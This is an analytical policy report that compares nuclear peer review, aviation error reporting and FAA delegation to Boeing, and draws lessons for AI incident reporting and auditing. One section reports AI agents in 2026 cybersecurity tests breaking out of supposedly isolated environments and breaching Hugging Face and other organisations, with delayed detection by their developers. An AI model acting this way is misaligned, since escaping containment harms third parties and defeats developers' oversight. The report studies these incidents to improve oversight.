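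Ellis had an interest in defending his organisation's practice, but what Rees saw in the earlier reports supports him. Aviation's confidential error-reporting systems also rely on people being more honest when they expect honesty to harm them less. INPO kept using peer pressure, since chief executives still saw each other's grades, though no longer the details behind them.

The public sees neither. The NRC's agreement with INPO treats INPO's reports as proprietary and has INPO submit a sworn statement justifying their secrecy. Without such protections, documents held by a public agency can become public. NRC (2020) lists INPO's 1982 and 1983 evaluations of the Browns Ferry and Hatch plants in its response to a freedom-of-information request.

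Because INPO's grades were secret, people living near Peach Bottom in 1985 were not told that INPO considered the plant badly run, though they had more reason than anyone to want to know. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking INPO itself. At least four-fifths of sites received one of the top two grades, which could mean that the industry was excellent or that its inspectors were generous. A new body could reduce this problem by publishing each year how many members received each grade, and by releasing individual grades after a delay. Neither step would expose what employees had told the inspectors.

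Peer review can also miss a serious fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid from leaking reactor coolant had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the high-pressure coolant. The corrosion had gone on for years, even though both INPO and the NRC inspected the plant.

At Peach Bottom, INPO knew what was wrong but could not get the company to act. Its evaluations are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the same thing happened at Davis-Besse or whether the inspectors missed the signs. The first problem calls for stronger sanctions and the second for better inspections. Davis-Besse also shows that a second inspector adds less protection if both can miss the same thing. A two-week visit every two years is better suited to judging how people work than to finding slow damage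 in a part that is hard to reach while the reactor runs.

### The record since 1979

US nuclear plants have performed much better since INPO's founding. The most common measure of performance is the capacity factor, the share of a plant's maximum possible output that it actually produces. Nuclear plants are cheap to run once built, so they normally operate whenever they can. A low capacity factor therefore usually means that something has forced a plant to stop.

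| Measure | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Average capacity factor | From under 50 percent to almost 91 percent | Early 1970s to 2010 |
| Risk of an unplanned outage | Fell faster than before the accident | After 1979 |
| INPO's index of safety and performance | Almost doubled | 1995 to 2004 |
| Collective radiation accident rate | Fell by a factor of six | 1980s to about 2010 |

The last figure comes from the Deepwater Horizon commission and the others from Taylor and Wolak. The commission also found that automatic emergency shutdowns had become significantly rarer. The United States has had no major nuclear accident since 1979, but such accidents are too rare for this to be much evidence of INPO's effect.

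Some of these measures are weaker than they look. INPO designed the index itself, and because the index includes the capacity factor, the two measures are not independent. The capacity factor is also an imperfect guide to safety, because a plant that keeps running when it should stop for repairs will score well until something breaks.

Figures on unplanned outages are more informative. A 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, which Taylor and Wolak summarise, estimated how likely each plant was to suffer an unplanned outage after running for a given time. This risk had been falling since each plant opened, presumably as operators gained experience, but it fell faster after Three Mile Island. The plants with the highest risk before the accident improved most. INPO concentrates on poor performers, so one would expect this pattern if its work were effective. However, plants that had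 merely been unlucky before 1979 would also have improved more than average, even without INPO.

Several other changes could explain the better performance. The number of companies operating nuclear plants fell from 45 in 1995 to about 25 by 2012, as experienced operators took over plants from smaller ones. Some state regulators began to reward owners for producing more. In 1988, for example, California fixed the price of power from the Diablo Canyon plant well above its running costs, so every extra hour of operation was profitable. Starting in the late 1990s, many plants also sold power in competitive wholesale markets.

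Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, studied how these markets affected safety. About half of the country's commercial reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent power producers, and she compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at the others over the same period. Safety improved after the sales, although critics had feared that the new owners would neglect it to save money, and the plants also generated more electricity. In a summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, she writes more cautiously that safety did not worsen and may have improved. A plant that has to stop after an incident earns nothing from the market, so its managers gain by preventing incidents.

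INPO cannot explain the difference Hausman found, because both groups of reactors belonged to it. Her result suggests that changes in ownership and markets explain some of the improvement since the late 1990s. Those changes cannot explain the earlier drop in unplanned outages that the 1996 study found.

For that earlier period, the main alternative explanation for the plants' improvement is NRC regulation. After Three Mile Island, the government tightened nuclear regulation and, among other reforms, created a separate enforcement office within the NRC. Regulation and peer review therefore changed at almost the same time at every plant, so no group of plants experienced only one of these changes. INPO probably helped, since it spread good operating practice and the plants' operation improved, but the evidence does not show how much of the improvement would have happened without it.

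INPO's task was also easier than Responsible Care's because improving safety often increased profit too. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says in Camacho (2026), *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10m. A plant that avoids one such shutdown by following INPO's advice saves about ten times what INPO spent per reactor in 2010.

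Taylor and Wolak warn that wholesale markets can also tempt a nuclear plant's owner to put off a repair when prices are high. When they wrote, a plant cost about $15 per megawatt-hour to run, and the average market price was $50 to $60. In Texas in the summer of 2011, the price reached $3,000. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would earn almost $3m an hour above its running costs, compared with about $40,000 at an average price. Four hours at the peak would bring in more than the $10m cost of an emergency shutdown.

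Hausman's results make it less likely that this temptation has harmed everyday safety. They are weaker evidence about rare catastrophes, which need only one owner to take one bad risk. Hausman, like Taylor and Wolak, points out that the plants are ageing, so past good results may not continue.

### Cutting federal inspections because the industry is safe

In March 2026 the NRC voted to cut the hours of its routine inspections by 38 percent. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) cites plants' better performance since 2000 as a reason. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* notes that the agency placed 90 of 95 reactors in its highest performance category for 2025. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does."

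The case for the cuts is that some inspections rarely find anything. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told staff that plants had largely taken control of security, radiation protection and emergency preparedness. The NRC is also keeping the inspectors based permanently at each plant. An NRC employee who spoke to Nilsen did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident, but said that federal inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed.

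The industry achieved its record under both INPO and a strong regulator, so that record doesn't show that INPO would do as well with a weaker regulator. Inspections that find little may still prevent problems, if plants prepare for them. The NRC's capacity is also shrinking as it loses experienced employees, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time staff, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. Peach Bottom suggests that a weaker NRC would also weaken INPO, particularly with the operators that most need correcting.

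Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the NRC, compares the situation to Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when the government effectively let the plant's owner police itself. The comparison is imperfect because INPO sends inspectors from other companies. But those companies have an interest in protecting the industry's reputation, and only the regulator has a duty to put the public first.

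### What depended on utilities that did not compete

The utilities that founded INPO sold power at regulated prices and did not compete for customers. Regulators let them pass reasonable costs on to customers, so they could spend money on safety without losing business to a cheaper rival. Their engineers could also show another utility how to avoid a shutdown without giving away anything their own employer could have sold.

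INPO survived the arrival of wholesale markets, which shows that peer review can coexist with some competition. But nuclear operators are unusual competitors, because one loses little when another improves. They all sell the same electricity, and more expensive plants usually set the market price. Even so, know-how has become somewhat commercial. Exelon, the largest US nuclear operator when Taylor and Wolak wrote, marketed the "Exelon way" of running a plant and managed reactors for other owners.

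Peer inspection was harder to apply to the oil industry. Michael Bromwich, the government's offshore drilling regulator, warned the Deepwater Horizon commission that companies might be reluctant to let inspectors see confidential technology. The commission noted that oil companies were more varied than nuclear utilities and would want assurance that cooperating would not lead to antitrust claims. It still recommended an industry safety institute, provided that it was separate from the industry's lobbying body and the government kept ultimate responsibility for safety.

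INPO is now having similar trouble with nuclear start-ups, many of them founded by technology entrepreneurs. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined its scheme for reactor suppliers. Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit fully because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Some of the others may still join, since most have never operated a reactor and insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to insure one.

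Frontier AI developers compete with each other much more directly than nuclear operators do. A visiting engineer from a rival could learn how a developer trains its models. A peer-review body for AI would therefore need permanent inspectors, or staff borrowed from companies that do not build frontier models, and would have to pay enough to attract them. Developers would also have to share a narrower range of detailed lessons, perhaps only those about safety failures and security weaknesses. INPO's confidential grades, briefings for chief executives and link to insurance depend less on the absence of competition, although the insurance link would require insurers willing to cover frontier AI risks.

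## How aviation collects reports of errors and acts on them

US airlines compete far more directly than nuclear operators do, but they still pool their employees' reports of mistakes and the recordings from their flights. They do this because the programs that collect this information hide who made each mistake and, within limits, protect that person from punishment. But someone also has to act on the information. Before a collision killed 67 people near Washington in January 2025, pilots, controllers and radar had recorded thousands of close approaches in the same airspace, and the government had not moved the helicopter route.

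### A report's path through NASA

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else who notices a hazard. Flying's *ASRS* traces it to the crash of TWA Flight 514, when the industry had no common way to share information about incidents. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started the programme in April 1975. That August it arranged for the space agency NASA to receive and analyse the reports, because it expected people to report more if the regulator never learned their names.

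Gabriel Accascina, a pilot, describes an error he reported in CircleID's *Safe for Whom*. He flew through a corner of controlled airspace in California because another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's instruction. He thought he had permission to enter, but the controller had told him to stay out. The mistake had no consequences, but the same confusion could have been fatal in heavier traffic.

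The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains what happens to a report like this. The form includes a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. They refer crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. They do not remove names from those reports. For all other reports, NASA can contact the reporter with questions before date-stamping the strip and returning it without keeping a copy. Staff also delete anything else that could identify the people involved, so NASA cannot later give anyone their names.

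The stamped strip also helps the reporter. The FAA may not use the report as evidence in enforcement, but it may hear of the violation from someone else, such as a controller. It can then still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence.
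- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she reported it within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she should have known about it.

These limits address much of the worry that immunity protects reckless people. A pilot who breaks a rule on purpose gets no protection. A careless pilot can file any number of reports, but once the FAA has found one violation, another within five years can bring a penalty.

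NASA's analysts then combine reports of the same event, classify them and add them to a public database that goes back to 1988. When a report describes an urgent hazard, they warn the people who can fix it. They also publish newsletters and studies. A pilot at a small flying club can therefore learn from an airline captain's mistake. But because reporting is voluntary, the database can show that a type of error happens but not how often.

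### Airline programmes, flight recorders and pooled data

Airlines run their own reporting programmes, known as Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAP). A committee with members from the airline's management, the union and the FAA reads each report. If the committee accepts it, nobody can use it to discipline the employee. The committee rejects reports that involve gross negligence, crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsehood. Unlike NASA, the committee's members can directly change how the airline operates. Air traffic controllers have a similar programme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), and must also report certain events, such as aircraft that come too close together.

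Flight Operations Quality Assurance (FOQA) uses data from aircraft recorders instead of crew reports. The data can reveal problems that a crew did not notice or chose not to report, but they cannot show why a pilot descended too fast.

The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) brings these sources together. A contractor, the MITRE Corporation, removes identifying details from the data, combines it and lets each member compare itself with the rest of the industry. Membership grew from 42 organisations in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines.

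| Programme | Source of the information | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Anyone in aviation, voluntarily | The public, without names |
| ASAP | Airline employees, voluntarily | The airline and ASIAS |
| ATSAP | Controllers, voluntarily | The FAA's air traffic arm and ASIAS |
| Mandatory occurrence reports | Controllers, by obligation | The FAA's air traffic arm and ASIAS |
| FOQA | Aircraft recorders | The airline and ASIAS |
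| ASIAS | The programmes above, plus radar and weather data | Members, mostly as totals |

Airlines contribute data to ASIAS on condition that outsiders see very little of it. Even the NTSB can request the data only for specific US airline accidents, and it needs the ASIAS board's approval both to receive the data and to publish it. These limits may be reasonable in exchange for the airlines' cooperation, but they prevent NTSB investigators from searching the data for signs of future accidents.

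### How the Commercial Aviation Safety Team chooses remedies

In January 1997, Boeing, the airlines' trade association and the pilots' union founded a joint safety team, according to Bozin, in *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*. TWA Flight 800 and ValuJet Flight 592 had recently crashed. AVweb's *Some Say FAA Safety Goals Achieved* reports that a White House commission set a goal the same year of cutting accidents by 80 percent within a decade. The industry's team became the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), in which companies, unions and the government work together.

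CAST's experts study past accidents and identify the failures that led to each one. They propose remedies and score them by how much risk each would remove and how practical it is. CAST then assigns each chosen remedy to an organisation that can carry it out, such as a manufacturer, the airlines or the FAA, and tracks whether it has done so. Members adopt the remedies voluntarily, but the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* explains that its inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST and ASIAS identified, and may watch an airline more closely if it has not.

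To compare remedies, CAST measures risk by counting each accident as the share of people aboard who died. Suppose there are three serious accidents in 10 million flights. The first kills everyone aboard, the second kills 30 of 120 people, and the third destroys the aircraft but kills nobody. They count as 1, 0.25 and 0, which adds up to 1.25 "full planeload equivalents". Dividing by 10 million flights gives a risk of 1 in 8 million, the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it. A remedy that would have prevented only the first accident would have removed 80 percent of the risk.

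The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents on US airlines, with deaths equivalent to 13.9 full planeloads. The average accident killed about a fifth of the people aboard. The total is only 0.6 planeloads a year, so a single crash with no survivors exceeds the yearly average, and the risk is only meaningful as an average over many years.

### How much of the 83 percent fall CAST can claim

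The FAA states that the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008 and presents this as a result of CAST's work. NHTSA (2016), a federal document on aviation's lessons for road safety, repeats the figure but credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

The percentage depends heavily on the choice of years. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* lists 380 deaths on US air carriers in 1996, 1 in 1998 and 3 in 2008. Deaths in 2008 were therefore 99 percent lower than in 1996 but three times as high as in 1998. The FAA's figure presumably compares averages over several years.

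Flying was also becoming safer worldwide. Flight Safety Foundation reports that a passenger's risk of death fell from 1 in 1.3 million in 1988–1997 to 1 in 2.7 million in 1998–2007. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that this risk has roughly halved every ten years for five decades. If the US risk started at 100, halving would have brought it to 50, but it fell 83 percent, to 17. That leaves about two-fifths of the fall to be explained by CAST and whatever else was different about the United States. CAST's share could be smaller than that, since US regulations and aircraft changed too, or larger if airlines elsewhere copied its remedies and so improved the worldwide figure.

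Evidence on single remedies is easier to interpret. According to an article from the Flight Safety Foundation (2009), no crew had ever accidentally flown a sound aircraft into the ground with a working terrain warning system on board. Even here, the equipment's makers deserve most of the credit for the invention. A body like CAST can help its members agree on which remedies to adopt first and press them to finish adopting them.

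### The collision near Reagan airport

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a PSA Airlines jet that was about to land at Reagan airport, killing everyone on both aircraft. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the probable cause included that the FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach and had failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. A helicopter flying over the Potomac's east bank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a jet descending normally to that runway.

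NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) compiles the warnings that preceded the accident. In 944,179 airline operations between October 2021 and December 2024, analysts found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 of these, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Most of the encounters were probably legal, because pilots are allowed to keep their distance by sight. Not all 15,214 should therefore be called near-collisions, but they were frequent enough to deserve an investigation.

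Voluntary reports had captured only a small fraction of these close calls. The ASRS database held 33 reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport from 1988 to 2024. In the most recent report, from April 2024, an airline pilot said controllers had not mentioned a helicopter about 300 feet below the plane, and suggested better separation from helicopters along the river. NASA's part of the system had worked, since anyone could read the pilot's warning months before the collision.

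The pooled data contained little information about close encounters near the runway. The airliners' collision-avoidance system does not tell pilots to climb or descend when they are below 900 feet, and about half of the airliners using Reagan did not record its milder alerts in their flight data. ASIAS had identified some risk at two places further from the airport. But commands to climb or descend were rarer around Reagan than nationally, at 13.9 per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7, so ranking airports by these commands would not have singled out Reagan. Two FAA systems measured the distances between aircraft, but nobody routinely added up the results. The FAA also had no standard definition of a close encounter, and Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that early and later estimates of the number of close encounters conflicted.

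Many of those involved did not know about the danger. PSA and the pilots' and controllers' unions told investigators they had not identified an increased risk of collision. A helicopter crew could trigger an alert in an airliner and never hear about it. One helicopter operator changed its procedures when it learned of its part in such alerts. The Army had no programme to monitor its helicopters' flight data, so it did not notice that about half the flights on the relevant stretch of the route had exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

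Controllers at the airport's tower had seen the danger. After a near-collision in the same area in 2013, their working group on helicopter traffic proposed moving or eliminating that part of the route. Members recalled hearing little about why their superiors did not adopt the idea. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for movements on the ground. Six weeks after the accident, the FAA removed that part of the route from the charts.

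The controllers' experience is the most worrying part of the case, because better data would not necessarily have made their superiors listen. The NTSB recommended creating a public database of close encounters and promptly notifying everyone involved in one, which would address the gaps in information. It also called for an audit and an independent review of the air traffic organisation's safety culture. Another remedy would be to require the responsible agency to answer each safety proposal in writing by a fixed date, with reasons, and to let an independent body review refusals.

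The collision also exposed a weakness in CAST's original method. Because the method measured risk by past deaths, it assigned no risk to hazards that had not yet killed anyone, including this route before the accident. The same problem would be much worse for AI, where the accidents that most need preventing have never happened.

### Who discovered the AI intrusions of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part (*Brief independent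 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. A reader commenting on Accascina's article claims that Anthropic did not examine its logs until OpenAI went public. The comment is a weak source, but the breaches had clearly gone undisclosed for months.

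| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its three breaches |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish reports on the Hugging Face attack |

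A confidential reporting system would not have shortened OpenAI's delay, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. OpenAI was in a similar position to the helicopter crews who did not know they had set off alarms. The victim had detected the break-in, but OpenAI did not realize it was responsible until a week after the attack ended.

A company may also know what happened and leave it out of its report. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, by Aleksandar Bauranov in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes how a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023 and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise omitted the dragging from its crash report. Eight months later, a Waymo vehicle also kept moving after hitting a metal barrier, which it pushed into five parked cars. The robotaxi industry has no confidential system for reporting near misses. Bauranov argues that when a dangerous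 fault is found in one company's vehicles, regulators should make every operator check for it.

### The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Hugging Face, Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat helped write the draft. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names the ASRS as an example to learn from. SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations, look for recurring failures and recommend remedies.

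Its members would have more obligations than pilots have under the ASRS. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that participating companies would have to disclose certain incidents and preserve detailed records of them. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would also have to meet deadlines, such as notifying customers within 72 hours. These duties would apply only to companies that choose to join, and a company has less reason to join the more it has to hide.

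The body receiving SAFE's reports would be less independent than NASA, which has neither a commercial interest in the reports it receives nor the power to punish anyone. Under the plan, no single vendor or part of the industry would control SAFE's findings. But Accascina points out that participating organisations would run SAFE, while governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". A government testing body like CAISI could receive reports on AI instead, though a developer might hesitate to describe its failures to the people who will test its next model.

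The larger gap is that SAFE has no power to waive penalties and would leave companies' legal obligations unchanged, whereas pilots report partly because it can save them from a penalty. The commenter on Accascina's article doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the summer's incidents, but aviation's immunity is narrower than this objection assumes because it excludes accidents and crimes. On similar terms, OpenAI would probably have received no protection for the attack on Hugging Face. Immunity would cover near misses, such as an agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed. Reports of near misses are the most important ones for a reporting system to collect, and excusing them would do the public little harm. Individual employees should have the same protection, since an engineer may want to report something that the company would rather keep quiet.

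The plan's commitment to public lessons is incomplete, because SAFE could publish tests, detection rules and guidance "where appropriate". Accascina asks who would decide what is safe to publish, and proposes that reports stay confidential while lessons become public by default, with narrow and temporary exceptions. The company whose system failed could correct errors but would not have the final say. His proposal is close to how the ASRS works. It would also help developers outside the exchange, who may otherwise repeat mistakes that its members already understand.

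SAFE would be weakest at detecting incidents that nobody reports. Air traffic controllers have radar, but no outsider has a comparable view of what AI agents are doing. The draft invites cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part, and they are the outsiders most likely to notice an intrusion. SAFE should match their reports with those of developers, much as aviation links pilots' and controllers' reports of the same event. If a victim could send technical details of an attack to every developer at once, each could search its own logs within hours.

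Outside researchers also need protection. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) argues that many flaws in AI systems go unreported because independent evaluators lack legal safeguards and have no reliable way to share their findings. It proposes a standard report form, legal language that developers can adopt to protect good-faith research, and a central body to pass each report to everyone the flaw affects.

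### Legal duties to report AI incidents

Some AI incident reporting is already mandatory. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, explains that California has required large frontier developers since January 2026 to report critical incidents to the state and publish their safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut's narrower law covers internal risk-reporting channels and whistleblower protection. Bills in Congress would require incident reporting nationally, but none had become law by late November 2026. The European Union's AI Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

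Compulsory and voluntary reporting can coexist. A report to the ASRS does not replace reports that the rules require, and US controllers file both kinds. For AI, the law could require reports of incidents that cause serious harm, and a separate confidential system could collect reports of near misses. If the same regulator received both, companies would have reason to describe their near misses vaguely.

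Any immunity would have to come from legislators. A waiver from California would not bind New York or the federal government, so a developer that operates nationally would still take a legal risk each time it reported a near miss. Congress could offer much broader protection by barring all regulators from using such reports as evidence, just as the FAA does not use reports made to NASA. Regulators could still act on anything they discovered themselves.

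## Letting companies or private auditors do the regulator's checks

Regulators can leave some of their checks to company employees or private bodies, a practice called delegation. The FAA delegates much of aircraft certification to manufacturers. It did so with the Boeing 737 MAX and misunderstood critical software that later contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. In 2026, Illinois and California passed laws on private auditors for AI. These auditors will be more independent of developers than Boeing's employees are of Boeing, but developers will still choose and pay them.

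### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme allows a company to perform some certification work on the agency's behalf. The FAA describes Boeing's ODA unit as an independent group that represents the agency within the company. Boeing employs the unit's members. Among other things, they may issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a newly built aircraft is fit to fly. They also check parts of new designs against the rules. The FAA still issues the certificate for each new design, supervises the unit, and can restrict its powers or refuse to renew them.

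Delegation uses engineers who know the aircraft better than inspectors do, and it frees inspectors for other work. When the FAA returned some certificate work to Boeing, it said more of its inspectors could then watch critical stages of assembly and check whether employees could report problems without retribution.

The arrangement's weakness is that a unit member who withholds an approval may delay an aircraft their employer wants to sell, and that employer decides the member's pay and promotion.

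### What the FAA misunderstood about the 737 MAX

The MAX differed in major ways from the previous generation of 737s, and the FAA approved it by amending the existing 737 certificate. One change was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. A false reading from a single sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the pilots lost control of both aircraft.

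The House Transportation Committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer FAA scrutiny. It also found that Boeing had withheld a troubling simulator result from the agency. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) reviewed the FAA's part in the certification. It concluded that limitations in the agency's guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software and gave inadequate guidance on adding new technology to existing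 aircraft.

Yet according to HSToday, the inspector general also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The process itself therefore had a serious flaw. The FAA decided how closely to examine a system based partly on how dangerous Boeing said it was. Once Boeing had underrated the danger of MCAS, the FAA was less likely to examine it closely enough to find the mistake.

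It is hard to say how much delegation contributed to this. If the FAA had done every check itself, it would still have relied on Boeing's description of the software and might still have misunderstood it. But more of its own engineers would have examined the details, and their careers would not have depended on Boeing. Some people at Boeing did see problems. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that warnings from specialised engineers went unheeded during the certification of the MAX and the 787, and that production staff on the MAX worked under "relentless" schedule pressure.

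### Boeing's delegated powers since the crashes

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, which addresses the missing information about MCAS. It also requires the FAA to approve new members of an ODA unit, whom companies could previously appoint themselves. This gives the FAA some control over who acts in its name, but the company still pays the unit's members.

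In September 2022, the FAA added a policy against interference with unit members. The FAA says that companies must investigate every allegation of interference and report the results, and that unit members may speak to FAA officials at any time.

These protections did not end the pressure. The 2020 act led to a review of Boeing's safety culture by a panel of experts from NASA, unions, airlines and elsewhere. The panel published its findings in February 2024, according to FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*. The panel, the inspector general and a Senate committee's report on whistleblowers all described undue pressure on unit members, and the Senate Commerce Committee cites all three as evidence that the problem had continued. Reports of pressure may also have increased because employees had a safer way to make them, so it is unclear from them whether pressure became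 more or less common.

In 2019 the FAA also took back Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, and it later did the same for the 787. The agency's statement links the MAX decision to the two crashes, while the Senate committee attributes both decisions to production quality problems. The difference matters because checking each finished aircraft helps find manufacturing faults but would not have revealed the dangerous flaws in the MCAS software, which were part of the approved design.

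The inspector general urged the FAA to set specific and measurable criteria for Boeing to meet before it got these powers back. The FAA agreed to do so by 30 September 2025. In May 2025, it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from 1 June. It later allowed Boeing to issue a limited number of airworthiness certificates. Most recently, after what it called months of safety review, it allowed Boeing to resume issuing certificates for new airplanes.

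The FAA may have had good evidence that Boeing had improved. But the renewal came before the criteria were due, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether Boeing met them or the agency just needed the help.

### Liability protection in exchange for private oversight

Several proposals would have outside private organisations check AI developers. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) suggests that governments authorise and supervise private bodies to oversee frontier developers. Developers would choose whether to take part, and those that met a body's heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm users caused by misusing their models.

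Ball argues that traditional regulation and standard-setting would adapt too slowly to AI. Under his plan, several bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, so a government could see which approach worked best. The bodies would oversee whole companies instead of individual models, because developers change their models almost weekly and may use them internally without releasing them.

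The protection would cover claims under tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, but not claims under consumer protection or civil rights laws. It would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 either, since OpenAI's agents carried it out without a malicious user.

The main objection is that developers will choose the most lenient overseer. Suppose the protection is worth $50m a year to a developer, and that complying with a strict overseer would cost $40m while complying with a lenient one would cost $5m. Both provide the same protection, so the developer gains $10m with the strict overseer and $45m with the lenient one. This gives overseers that want clients a reason to relax their standards.

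The government could cancel the developer's protection if it discovered that the overseer was too lenient. In this example, the strict overseer would be the better choice only if the chance of discovery exceeded 70 percent, because 70 percent of the $50m protection equals the $35m saved by choosing the lenient one. If every overseer had to enforce a minimum standard costing $30m, the lenient overseer would save the developer only $10m, and the threshold would fall to 20 percent. A minimum standard therefore makes it much easier for the government to prevent overseer-shopping, but someone in government has to understand the technology well enough to set it.

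Ball recognises this risk, which he calls a "race to the bottom", and his plan includes safeguards against it. He could also argue that developers currently face few rules written specifically for them, so even imperfect oversight might be an improvement. But the public would give up some of its right to sue in exchange for that oversight, so victims of misuse could end up worse off with a lenient overseer than with none.

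California considered a similar bargain. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, as the source of the bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version would have had courts presume a developer had taken reasonable care if its model held certification from an approved body when the injury occurred. The injured person could still have won by proving otherwise.

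Legislators removed that presumption. Under the law as signed, having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Victims keep their claims, but developers have less reason to pay for a voluntary audit. The weak response to the in-depth part of EPA's nanomaterials programme suggests that few developers will get audited unless customers, insurers or another law require it.

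### What California and Illinois require

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Illinois had enacted SB 315 in July, becoming the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Tam notes that some bills in Congress would also require such audits. Six technology companies promised outside audits in the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026.

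| | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Nobody | Nobody | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500m |
| Who approves the auditor | A state agency, if the auditor applies | A state agency registers auditors but does not endorse them | Nobody; the developer chooses |
| What access the auditor gets | Not specified | Not specified | All materials reasonably necessary |
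| Who receives the audit report | Not specified | The audited company | The company; the state and public get redacted copies |
| When it begins | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028 |

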